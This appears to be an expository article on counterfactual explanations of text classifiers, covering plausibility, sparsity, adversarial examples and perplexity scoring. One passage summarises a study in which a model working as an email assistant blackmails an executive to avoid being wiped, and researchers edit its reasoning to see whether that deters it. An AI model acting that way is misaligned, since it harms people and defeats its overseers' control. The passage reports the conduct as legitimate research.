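# Plausibility and Sparsity in Counterfactual Explanations of Text and Code Models

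## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it fails without constraints

A counterfactual explanation explains one output of a machine-learning model by presenting a changed input for which the model gives a different output. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the same applicant at £45,000. The higher income is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. The applicant learns something usable about the decision without having to understand a model that may have millions of parameters. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed this form of explanation to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or try to get a different result next time.

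Write f for the explained model (the model whose prediction needs explaining), x for the original input and y′ for some output other than the one the model gave. The task is then:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is a distance, a rule that turns the difference between two inputs into a number. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) states the problem for text in this way. The condition f(x′) = y′ is called validity. The flip rate is the share of changed inputs in a dataset that change the model's prediction. Wachter and colleagues solved a softer version by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) and raising the weight λ until the model's output came close enough to y′.

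The phrase "closest possible world", which they use for the ideal x′, goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. He held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the world most like ours in which S holds. Philosophers have never agreed on how to measure likeness between worlds, and the formula likewise doesn't specify how to measure the distance d.

Without constraints, a search that follows the formula correctly can still return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction, using plain squared distance for d. The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1,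 the search proposed impossible grade-point averages instead, such as 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Rescaling each feature by its usual spread brought the grades back into a sensible range.

### Four edits to one sentence

Methods built for tables of numbers transfer badly to text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A salary can rise by a pound at a time, but no sentence lies halfway between "moving" and "dull". A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, as when a sentiment classifier sorts text into positive and negative. Wachter and colleagues name an earlier method that did work on text, by David Martens and Foster Provost, which looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult" but could not add words.

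Later methods mostly rely on a generator, a program or language model that proposes changed inputs to test on the model being explained. A common choice is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. If the last word of "The film is slow but moving" is hidden, such a model will propose words that often end sentences of that kind, but none of them may change the classifier's prediction.

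Take a sentiment classifier that labels "The film is slow but moving" positive, and stipulate that each of these edits makes it answer negative:

| Edit | Changed sentence | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | The film is slow but qx | 1 of 6 |
| B | The film is slow but dull | 1 of 6 |
| C | The film is slow and dull | 2 of 6 |
| D | I walked out after an hour | 6 of 6 |

All four are valid, and a method that produced them would have a flip rate of 100%. They are not equally good explanations.

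We cannot tell from edit A ("slow but qx") alone which of two explanations for the flip is correct. The classifier may have relied on "moving", so that losing the word was enough to change the label. Or it may respond erratically to "qx", a string that was rare in its training data, and label almost any sentence containing it negative. The second possibility matters a great deal to someone hardening the classifier against attack, but not to someone who wants to know how it treats film reviews, because reviewers do not write "qx".

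Edit D ("I walked out after an hour") is a natural negative review, but it shares no words with the original, so the reader cannot tell which change flipped the prediction. It would work equally well as a counterfactual for any other positive review, so it gives no information about this one.

Edit B ("slow but dull") keeps five words fixed and changes the sixth. It shows that, given the other five, the positive label depended on the last word. It doesn't show whether the label changed because "moving" was removed or because "dull" was added, though a further edit with a neutral word such as "long" could help to settle this. It also doesn't show that "slow" was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that, although a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect.

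Edit C ("slow and dull") reads better than B because "but" suggests a contrast, and "dull" doesn't contrast with "slow". But replacing "but" with "and" is unnecessary, since B flips the label without it. A reader who saw only C might conclude that the conjunction mattered. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes the same problem in lending. If a counterfactual loan application makes the same changes as the closest one but also switches the applicant's gender, the applicant will think gender contributed to the refusal, even if the model ignored it.

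The two constraints address these failures. Plausibility requires that the changed input could have come from the distribution of inputs the explained model is meant for, and A violates it. Sparsity requires that few words, tokens or program elements change, and D violates it. The formula already penalizes D through the distance d, so D occurs only when a generator rewrites freely and nobody enforces d. The formula does not protect against A, since A and B have the same distance if d counts changed words.

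With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a six-token sentence has about 180,000 one-token replacements, and most of them are not English. A search that looks only for the nearest input that flips the prediction could therefore easily return something like A.

### The same formula as an attack

Suppose the classifier also labels "The film is slow but touching" negative. Any English speaker would still call that sentence positive, so this is an adversarial example, a small change that makes a model err although the correct answer has not changed. Security researchers look for such changes to break models or to harden them, and they find them by solving nearly the same minimisation. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name".

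They did see differences between attacks and explanations. Attacks on images tend to make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas an explanation should change a few things a person can name. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that it matters at least as much that x′ comes from a possible world as that it is close to x, which is in effect the case for plausibility.

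Freiesleben argues that the two are different kinds of object, and the central argument is short. Imagine a classifier that is always right. One can still ask it for the nearest input with a different label: start from a handwritten 3 and it will point to a similar-looking 9. So counterfactuals exist for this classifier. Adversarial examples do not, since it never errs. Freiesleben's definitions follow from there:

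- An *alternative* to x is any x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x. Its correct label does not matter.
- An *adversarial* is an alternative within some chosen distance ε of x that the model also misclassifies, meaning that f(x′) differs from the true label.

Freiesleben treats the second difference, that an explanation must be the closest valid change while an attack need only be near enough, as the lesser one. An attack still works if a closer one exists, while an explanation then serves its purpose somewhat less well. Taken literally, the requirement would disqualify edit C, because B is closer. It amounts to minimality, the condition that no smaller valid change exists. Almost nobody can verify this for free text, because it would mean checking every shorter edit. In practice, the term "counterfactual explanation" includes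 changed inputs that are close but not proven to be the closest, and it has that looser sense from here on.

The same search yields explanations for loan applications but attacks for images. Freiesleben argues that this is because real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's answers on such inputs are unreliable. This is less likely for tables with a few meaningful columns. Judging by the count of one-token replacements above, text resembles images in this respect, although a token carries meaning in a way that a pixel does not.

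Browne and Swift (2020) offer a rival account in *Semantics and explanation*. They hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in semantics, since people understand what a change in income means but not what a change in a single pixel means. Freiesleben replies that researchers have built adversarial attacks on tables of meaningful features by altering the ones experts consider irrelevant. The reply looks even stronger for text, where "touching" is as meaningful as "dull" but only one of the two edits exposes an error.

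Researchers in natural language processing usually distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples more strictly than Freiesleben does. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) write in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that an adversarial example keeps the original's correct label, while a counterfactual should have a different one. Wang and colleagues likewise say that a counterfactual should ideally change the human's judgement along with the model's. "Slow but touching" can therefore be a counterfactual explanation under Freiesleben's convention but not under this stricter one.

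Freiesleben's more permissive rule seems better for explaining a model. If replacing "moving" with "touching" flips the label, the classifier is responding to the word "moving" rather than to the sentiment it expresses, and an explanation should show this. The stricter rule makes sense when counterfactuals are used as new training data, because the changed text then needs a changed label. Applied to explanations, it would filter out the cases in which the model is wrong.

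Neither convention handles edit A well. "The film is slow but qx" has no agreed correct label, so it is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, but it still qualifies as a counterfactual because it changes only one word. Separating explanations from attacks therefore does not remove the need for a plausibility test.

### How similar the methods are in practice

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. Their first results concern a model whose score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, with the decision boundary at zero. The shortest way to the boundary runs straight along the weight vector w, and every method they examined takes it:

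- The search of Wachter and colleagues, aimed at a target score s and tuned to land on it exactly, moves x by (s − f(x))/‖w‖² times w.
- DeepFool moves x by −f(x)/‖w‖² times w.
- The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner moves x by c times w, where c is a constant the attacker sets.

If s = 0, the first two steps are identical, and if c is also chosen to match, so is the third. For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the difference between the results, which shrink as x gets closer to the boundary. They extended these bounds to neural networks by treating the network as linear around each input.

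A plausibility constraint does not always distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an attack. The counterfactual method C-CHVAE and the attack NAE both try to stay on the data manifold, the region of the input space where real data lie. Each encodes x as a point in the compressed space of a generative model, looks for the smallest shift there that changes the classifier's answer once decoded, and returns the decoded result. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same objective if they share an encoder and decoder and the user has not marked any feature as unchangeable.

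They then ran all the methods on a logistic regression and a small neural network, using three datasets about income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how each method had changed them and correlated the rankings. Gradient-based methods agreed closely with each other, as did manifold-based methods, with average correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. C-CHVAE and the two gradient-based attacks agreed less, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.86. So in these experiments, whether a method stayed on the manifold affected the result more than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

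C-CHVAE and NAE agreed almost perfectly in these experiments partly because they used the same decoder. More importantly, Pawelczyk and colleagues counted any change of prediction as a successful attack, even if the new prediction was correct. A loan applicant who is approved after earning more would count as a successful attack, although the model made no mistake. Their results show that the algorithms coincide, which is compatible with Freiesleben's claim that the concepts differ. All their real data were tabular, so the correlations shouldn't be assumed to hold for text.

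A manifold constraint rules out "qx" but not "touching", which is entirely plausible. It also doesn't change the model being explained. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, point out that one can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that remains highly vulnerable to implausible ones. If the classifier behaves erratically on strange strings, readers won't learn this from a generator that never proposes them.

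Their remedy is to change how the model is trained. During training, they generate counterfactuals by gradient descent and penalise the model when the finished ones look unlike real members of the target class. They also use the unfinished ones as adversarial examples that the model must learn to resist. In their experiments, this cut the implausibility of the resulting counterfactuals by up to 90% and made the models more robust to attack. Anyone who cannot retrain the model has to impose plausibility on the changed inputs instead.

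## Deciding what counts as a plausible input

The main argument for requiring changed inputs to be plausible is that when an input is unlike anything in its training data, a classifier may change its answer only because it is fragile, which doesn't reveal the reasons for its original prediction. Edit A ("slow but qx") is an example of this problem.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, describe an imaginary classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer whenever a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" flips the label to negative. An explanation based on that deletion would name "was" as the reason for the positive label, although the classifier labels complete sentences by their sentiment.

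Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that when deleting words changes a single trained model's prediction, the deletion clearly caused the change, so reporting it is accurate. But they argue that most people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, the prediction depends more on factors that the training data doesn't determine, such as the random starting weights and the designer's choice of settings. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on such inputs "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

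Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with the mask token, the placeholder that masked language models use for a hidden word. Every explanation then compares the prediction with the classifier's output for the mask token, which never occurred in the dictionary. A second classifier, trained on the same dictionary from different starting weights, could give different explanations even if it had learned the same things about words.

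### Four meanings of "plausible"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties, which often come apart:

| Meaning | Requirement | A changed review that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | It reads as natural language | The film is slow but qx |
| Likely under the training distribution | It resembles the texts the classifier learned from | The tenant is slow but paying |
| Typical of the target class | It resembles texts that carry the new label | The film is slow but touching |
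| Possible in the world | It describes something that could be the case | The silent film has dull dialogue |

The sentence about the tenant is good English, but a classifier of film reviews has probably seen nothing like it. Training data can also contain plenty of text that isn't good English. Real reviews have typos, slang and fragments, and many of the about 70,000 items in SST-2, a standard dataset for sentiment classifiers, are phrases cut out of longer sentences.

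The argument about fragile predictions most directly supports the second meaning. In that argument, fluency matters only as a sign that the text resembles the classifier's training data. Requiring the changed text to be typical of its new class is stricter and harder to justify, since it would exclude "slow but touching", the edit that exposes a mistake. Whether the changed input could really occur matters most to readers who have to act on an explanation, such as a loan applicant, who cannot become younger. This criterion is harder to apply to text, because reviewers exaggerate and joke. Programs can also be checked in other ways, such as by testing whether the changed code still compiles.

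Wang and colleagues treat fluency as the text equivalent of plausibility in tabular data, and most of the field does the same in practice. This is probably because any language model can score fluency, whereas checking the other three properties requires the training data, the labels or knowledge of the world.

### Whose distribution counts

As defined earlier, an input is plausible if it is the kind the explained model is meant for. Such inputs usually resemble the model's training data, but a company may train a classifier on film reviews and use it on kettle reviews. A changed kettle review can then be plausible even though the classifier's output for it is unreliable. The explanation should include such cases because the classifier will receive inputs like these in use.

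The generator also has its own training distribution. BERT, a widely used masked language model, learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the probabilities it assigns to words reflect their use in encyclopedias and novels. Further training on texts from the target domain reduces this mismatch, though perhaps not by much. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT further on film reviews, and its average loss on hidden words in unseen reviews fell only from 3.50 to 3.29.

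Plausibility is harder to judge when the edited text is a model's own reasoning. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers edit these steps to find out which ones affect the answer. An edited step can be fluent and sensible even if the model would never have written it at that point.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning so far, and off-policy if not. They tested the difference in a fictional scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. In some runs, the model blackmails the executive. They inserted sentences that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. For the off-policy version, they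 wrote sentences by hand or took them from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many continuations from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while the resampled ones changed it much more and eliminated it for some targets. Macar and colleagues also checked how the reasoning continued immediately after each insertion. It continued as if the inserted sentence were not there after 11.4% of the resampled sentences, compared with 24.5% of the handwritten ones, 26.1% of those from other models and 27.6% of those the same model had written elsewhere. Sentences from the same model worked no better than the other off-policy sentences, so the effect depended on how well a sentence fit the preceding text, not on who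 wrote it.

A larger effect is not necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent measure of how much a moment of doubt should matter. The resampled sentences also tend to be more specific than the handwritten ones. For example, "However, that's speculative" refers to the thought before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. On mathematics problems, the local result reversed, with 32.3% of resampled sentences having no effect, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones.

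Asking a model whether an edit looks like its own work cannot replace resampling. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought they showed to four open models and warned the models that the chains might have been altered. The models usually detected changes only modestly better than guessing, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They also did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own. A model's failure to notice an edit is therefore weak evidence that it could have written the edit itself.

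### Scoring plausibility

The most common score is perplexity. For a text x made of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that a language model such as GPT-2 assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40.

A masked language model can use the text on both sides. Hide each token in turn, record how badly the model predicts it, and average:

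L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | all the other tokens of x)

The loss ratio compares this average after and before the edit:

R = L(x′) / L(x)

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a method for editing a text until a classifier's output changes. The paper computes the ratio with the language model T5 and aims for 1.0, which means the edited text is exactly as predictable as the original. Wang and colleagues describe a slightly different ratio, which compares masked copies of a text with the unmasked text, so fluency figures from different papers may not be comparable.

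For the running example, stipulate the perplexities below and, as a simplification, treat the average loss as the logarithm of perplexity:

| Text | Perplexity | Average loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: The film is slow but moving | 40 | 3.69 | 1.00 |
| A: The film is slow but qx | 900 | 6.80 | 1.84 |
| B: The film is slow but dull | 90 | 4.50 | 1.22 |
| C: The film is slow and dull | 45 | 3.81 | 1.03 |
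| D: I walked out after an hour | 30 | 3.40 | 0.92 |

A is the outlier on both scores, though the logarithm makes the gap look smaller. Its perplexity is 22.5 times that of the original, but its loss ratio is only 1.84. B ranks first on neither score. D, the complete rewrite, has the lowest perplexity, and C, which changes a conjunction unnecessarily, has the loss ratio closest to the target of 1.0. A fluency score is therefore useful for rejecting gibberish but poor for ranking the remaining edits.

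Even the rejection of gibberish depends on the length of the text. In the six-token sentence, "qx" adds about 18.7 to the total loss (6 × 3.11). In a 200-token review with the same starting average, the same string would raise the average by only 0.09, giving a loss ratio of about 1.025, slightly better than C's. For long texts, scoring a window around the edit is safer than scoring the whole document.

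Other defects come from using a language model's score to measure plausibility. A general model will give "The tenant is slow but paying" a good score, because its training covered many subjects. It also gives better scores to common words, so "The film is slow but soporific" will score worse than "The film is slow but bad", although a critic could easily have written the first. A method that selects for low perplexity will therefore produce blander wording, and may miss a flip that depends on a rarer word. Wang and colleagues also point out a circularity. Some methods discard candidates that GPT-2 scores as unnatural, and then tend to beat unfiltered methods on fluency scores. Using a different language model for the evaluation would reduce this advantage.

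Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of plausibility. Macar and colleagues also let an agent use the model's token probabilities when choosing sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, which suggests that a text can consist of fairly probable tokens without being text the model would generate.

Density estimates try to measure likeness to the training data more directly. An encoder e turns each text into a vector, and the score of a changed input depends on how many training texts x₁ to x_N lie near it:

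density(x′) ∝ (1/N) Σ exp( −‖e(x′) − e(xᵢ)‖² / 2h² )

The width h sets how near a training text must be to count. If only training texts with the new label are included, the estimate measures how typical a text is of the target class. The formula should give the sentence about the tenant a low score, but the result depends on h and the encoder. If the encoder places "slow but qx" close to "slow but dull", the first will count as plausible. A simpler option is to fine-tune a language model on the classifier's training texts and use its perplexity, since a language model already estimates how probable texts are.

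Vectors can also help check an editing method as a whole. Rychener and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either one sentence or an equal number of words chosen at random. They then measured how far each set of edited texts had moved from the originals in BERT's vector space, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The distance was 8.6 when they removed words and 4.1 when they removed sentences. They also trained a classifier to tell edited passages from intact ones. It succeeded much more often when five words had been removed than when a sentence had. For sentence removal, it did little better than chance with three of the four language models, but it could still detect the shortened texts from RoBERTa's vectors.

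### Do implausible inputs distort explanations?

Most of the evidence is about a related kind of explanation, which scores every word by its importance to the prediction. These methods also change the input and measure the effect on the output, but they average over many changes and don't require the label to flip, so their results apply only indirectly to counterfactual explanations.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes a word and measures its importance by the drop in the classifier's probability. Two groups objected that the remaining text is often not proper language. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed sampling likely replacements from a language model. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed averaging the classifier's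 output over replacements, weighted by their probability, and reported more accurate importance scores.

Pham and colleagues tested that claim on three tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and questions about paragraphs of around 300 tokens (MultiRC). They used six measures of quality but did not apply all six to every task.

Two of the measures remove the highest-scoring words and record how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Leave-one-out did best when the test deleted the words. When the test replaced them with BERT's suggestions, the averaging method did best, which is the result Kim and colleagues had reported. Each method did best on the test that altered text the way it does, so neither result is much evidence of which method is better.

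Two more measures involve retraining the classifier after removing or replacing the top-scoring words, which should make it do badly if those words mattered. With 10% of the words deleted, its accuracy fell to 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for averaging, a small but significant advantage for leave-one-out. None of the other comparisons showed a significant difference. On the fifth measure, overlap with words people highlighted, leave-one-out did better on all three datasets.

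The last measure scrambles the classifier's final layer. Importance scores ought to change a great deal, since the classifier no longer knows anything useful. On film reviews, 71% of the leave-one-out scores changed sign but only 62% of the averaged ones. The reason is easy to derive. Let p be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, f the classifier's output with that word in place, and g its average output with the other replacements. Then:

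importance = f − [p·f + (1 − p)·g] = (1 − p)(f − g)

Because f and g lie between 0 and 1, the importance cannot exceed 1 − p. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's importance is at most 0.0003, regardless of the classifier's output. (Pham and colleagues work with log-odds, where such words also score close to zero.) Predictable words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% to 65% of tokens, depending on the dataset.

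A counterfactual search avoids this flaw because putting the original word back never flips the label. But once "hot" is excluded, all the other candidates together have a probability of 0.0003, so no plausible one-word replacement exists. The generator has to change the whole phrase "hot air balloons", which makes the explanation less sparse.

Pham and colleagues then asked why natural replacements had not helped, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost on changed inputs:

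| Change to the input | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Many words deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

LIME is a popular method that removes random sets of words, on average about half the text, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. With so much text missing, filling the gaps with natural replacements suggested by BERT did improve LIME's results on every retraining test. With 30% of the top-scoring words deleted, for example, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 70.8% instead of 77.5% (lower is better). But the new scores did not agree any better with human highlights, even after BERT was trained further on film reviews.

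This evidence suggests that deleting a single word lowers accuracy only slightly on average. Some of that drop isn't model error, because deleting "not" can change the correct answer. The sentiment classifier was also trained on the fragments in SST-2, which may have made it unusually tolerant of sentences with missing words.

Counterfactual explanations need plausibility even when they change only one word. The table averages over all deletions, whereas a counterfactual search keeps only the changes that flip the label. If a classifier fails on one deletion in thirty, independently each time, a search through thirty deletions has about a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, which it will present as an explanation. A better search is more likely to find these rare failures.

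Hase and colleagues provide some evidence of this effect. They searched for small sets of words that would keep a classifier confident in its answer when all other words were removed. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, random search found sets that left ordinary BERT classifiers 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the original inputs plus copies with 50% to 95% of the tokens removed. The best sets random search found for these classifiers left them 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. Apparently, a few words had seemed sufficient because the ordinary classifiers were overconfident on text with missing words. But the new classifiers may also have learned to rely on different words.

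They call this method Counterfactual Training, a name Altmeyer and colleagues later gave to a different method. It trains the classifier on the strange inputs so that they are no longer unusual for it. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on stripped inputs by up to 22.9 points.

They also removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five different ways and compared how well classifiers still recovered the original label. Hiding the words from the model's attention or substituting the mask token worked best. Averaging over a language model's replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the inputs are, which would count against natural replacements, but the proxy seems wrong in this case. If only "The film is" survives from a negative review, a language model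 may well add "great", and a good classifier should then answer "positive" because the replacement has added new evidence. Edit B is ambiguous in the same way, since its effect could come from losing one word or gaining another.

Another way to keep inputs natural is to remove larger units, such as sentences. Rychener and colleagues compared sentence removal with LIME on a classifier that judges whether a passage answers a question. The sentence containing the answer is known, and the explanation should pick it out. With ten changed inputs each, sentence removal scored 88.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct sentence, and LIME scored 37.7. With a hundred inputs, LIME reached 58.0. Plausibility is only one possible reason for the gap. LIME also had a much harder search, because a five-sentence passage has 32 subsets of sentences but more than 10⁴¹ subsets of its 138 or so words. In addition,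 the correct answer is a whole sentence, which favors sentence removal.

In the most recent test, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) masks a set of words, leaves the rest unchanged, and prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a single fluent completion. Half of the 20 completions per text are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to push it towards another. The prompt forbids synonyms in the second group, because the language model otherwise tends to replace "terrible" with "poor" when "great" is needed. A linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs then provides the importance scores.

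They compared these scores with human highlights on 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a highlighted word ranks above one that is not highlighted, so random ranking scores 0.5:

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Toxicity (HateXplain) | Grammar (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, uses the classifier's internals | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
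| LLiMe, free paraphrase by a language model | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME's score of 0.255 means that its ranking is largely backwards, and reversing it would give 0.745, better than any method in the table. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text that carries no signal, but an absence of signal would give about 0.5. Something systematic must have gone wrong with LIME on that dataset, so the improvement over it does not isolate the value of fluency.

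Comparing the scores with human highlights is also a problem, because the highlights show which words people consider important, and the classifier may use others. LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that look important, such as strong sentiment words, and replaces them using a language model whose output reflects what people find toxic or ungrammatical. Both steps could bring the scores closer to human opinion without making them more faithful to the classifier. The test included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which makes it harder to tell whether the scores reflect the classifier or human opinion.

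The comparison with LLiMe is more useful because both methods produce fluent text. LLiMe lets a language model paraphrase freely, and on film reviews it did worse than LIME's random deletions. A free paraphrase can alter vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so there is no way to tell which change affected the prediction.

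## Measuring how much was changed

The problem with free paraphrases grows quickly with the number of changes. If an edit makes k separate changes, any of the 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty combinations might have been enough to flip the label, so sparser edits leave fewer possibilities. Edit B ("slow but dull") makes one change and leaves one combination. Edit C ("slow and dull") makes two changes and leaves three combinations (the conjunction, the adjective, or both). An edit with ten changes leaves 1,023.

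Sparse explanations also resemble the ones people give each other. Tim Miller reviewed over 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from what may be an infinite number. Their choice depends on the alternative they have in mind. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* illustrates this with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" The answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" explains why the answer isn't "on the bed", and replacing "clean" with "dirty" explains why it isn't "in the laundry hamper".

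A short edit should also be easier to take in. AI researchers usually attribute this to the limits of working memory, but Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, think it has more to do with how people learn categories. People learning to sort unfamiliar items prefer examples that differ in a single feature, unless they already know that some features depend on each other. That exception probably matters for language, since a fluent reader may see edit C as one change because "and" follows naturally once "dull" has replaced "moving".

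Keane and Smyth noted that nobody had specifically tested the psychological argument on explanations of AI models. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) later had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Overall, the ratings had almost no correlation with the number of changed features or the total size of the change (both below 0.1). So we shouldn't assume that readers will like a sparser explanation better. But the study highlighted the changed features, which makes a long list of changes easier to follow. High ratings also don't show that readers drew the right conclusion, and the argument about candidate causes doesn't depend on what readers like.

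### How rare sparse counterfactuals are in existing data

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the original in at most two features. In their example, an app predicts that a man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the alcohol limit for driving. A good counterfactual changes only the time, to an hour and a half. A bad one changes the time to three hours, the stomach to full, the units to 6.5 and the sex to female.

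They wanted to take counterfactuals from real cases, which are plausible because they occurred. To see how many good ones exist, they took 20 standard tabular datasets, paired cases from different classes and counted the features that differed in each pair. In nearly every dataset, under 1% of pairs differed in only one or two features, and most pairs differed in more than four. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal didn't add many good ones.

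These percentages are shares of pairs, so we can't tell from them how many cases lack a good counterfactual. The blood-alcohol data had 19 million pairs, of which 1.5%, or 285,000, were good. That is about 60 for each of the 9,291 cases if they were spread evenly. In one of the credit datasets, by contrast, the share of good pairs rounds to zero, which means at most about 50 pairs for 653 applicants.

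Existing text must contain almost no sparse counterfactuals, since two people almost never write reviews that differ by one word. A person or a generator has to write them, and their plausibility then needs checking.

### Counting the edits

In a table with fixed columns, sparsity is a simple count, known as L0:

L0(x, x′) = number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

This fails for text when an edit adds or removes a word. If we put "Honestly" in front of "The film is slow but moving", every word moves one place, so every position differs.

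The usual remedy is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of x and the first j words of x′. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

The three options are deleting a word, inserting a word, and keeping or substituting a word, where c = 0 if the two words match and c = 1 if they don't. Adding "Honestly" now counts as one edit.

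MiCE divides this distance by the number of words in the original. For the running example, that gives:

| Edit | Changed sentence | Distance | Divided by 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The film is slow but qx | 1 | 0.17 |
| B | The film is slow but dull | 1 | 0.17 |
| C | The film is slow and dull | 2 | 0.33 |
| D | I walked out after an hour | 6 | 1.00 |

The score puts D last, as it should.

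*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) divide by the length of the longer text rather than the original. Both rules give the same scores for the four edits above, but adding six words to the original sentence scores 1.00 by MiCE's rule and 0.50 by the other. Although MiCE describes its score as running from 0 to 1, replacing the sentence with twelve new words would score 2.00.

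Dividing by length also hides how many changed words could have caused the new prediction. MiCE's edits to film reviews had an average ratio of 0.173, almost the same as edit B's. But those reviews have about 230 tokens, so the typical edit changed around 40 words. The raw count is worth reporting alongside the ratio.

The flip rate belongs alongside the distance, because an edit that changes nothing has a perfect distance of zero. Kalyvas and colleagues asked language models to edit texts to flip the models' own predictions. When the models first named the evidence for a prediction and then edited that evidence, the edits were smaller but flipped the prediction less often.

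### The unit can change the ranking

So far the unit has been the word, but one can also count characters, phrases, or the subwords into which a tokenizer splits text. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "soporific" into three pieces and leaves all the other words whole, and that the sentence has three phrases ("The film", "is slow", "but moving"). The distances from the original are then:

| Changed ending | Characters | Subwords | Words | Phrases |
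|---|---|---|---|---|
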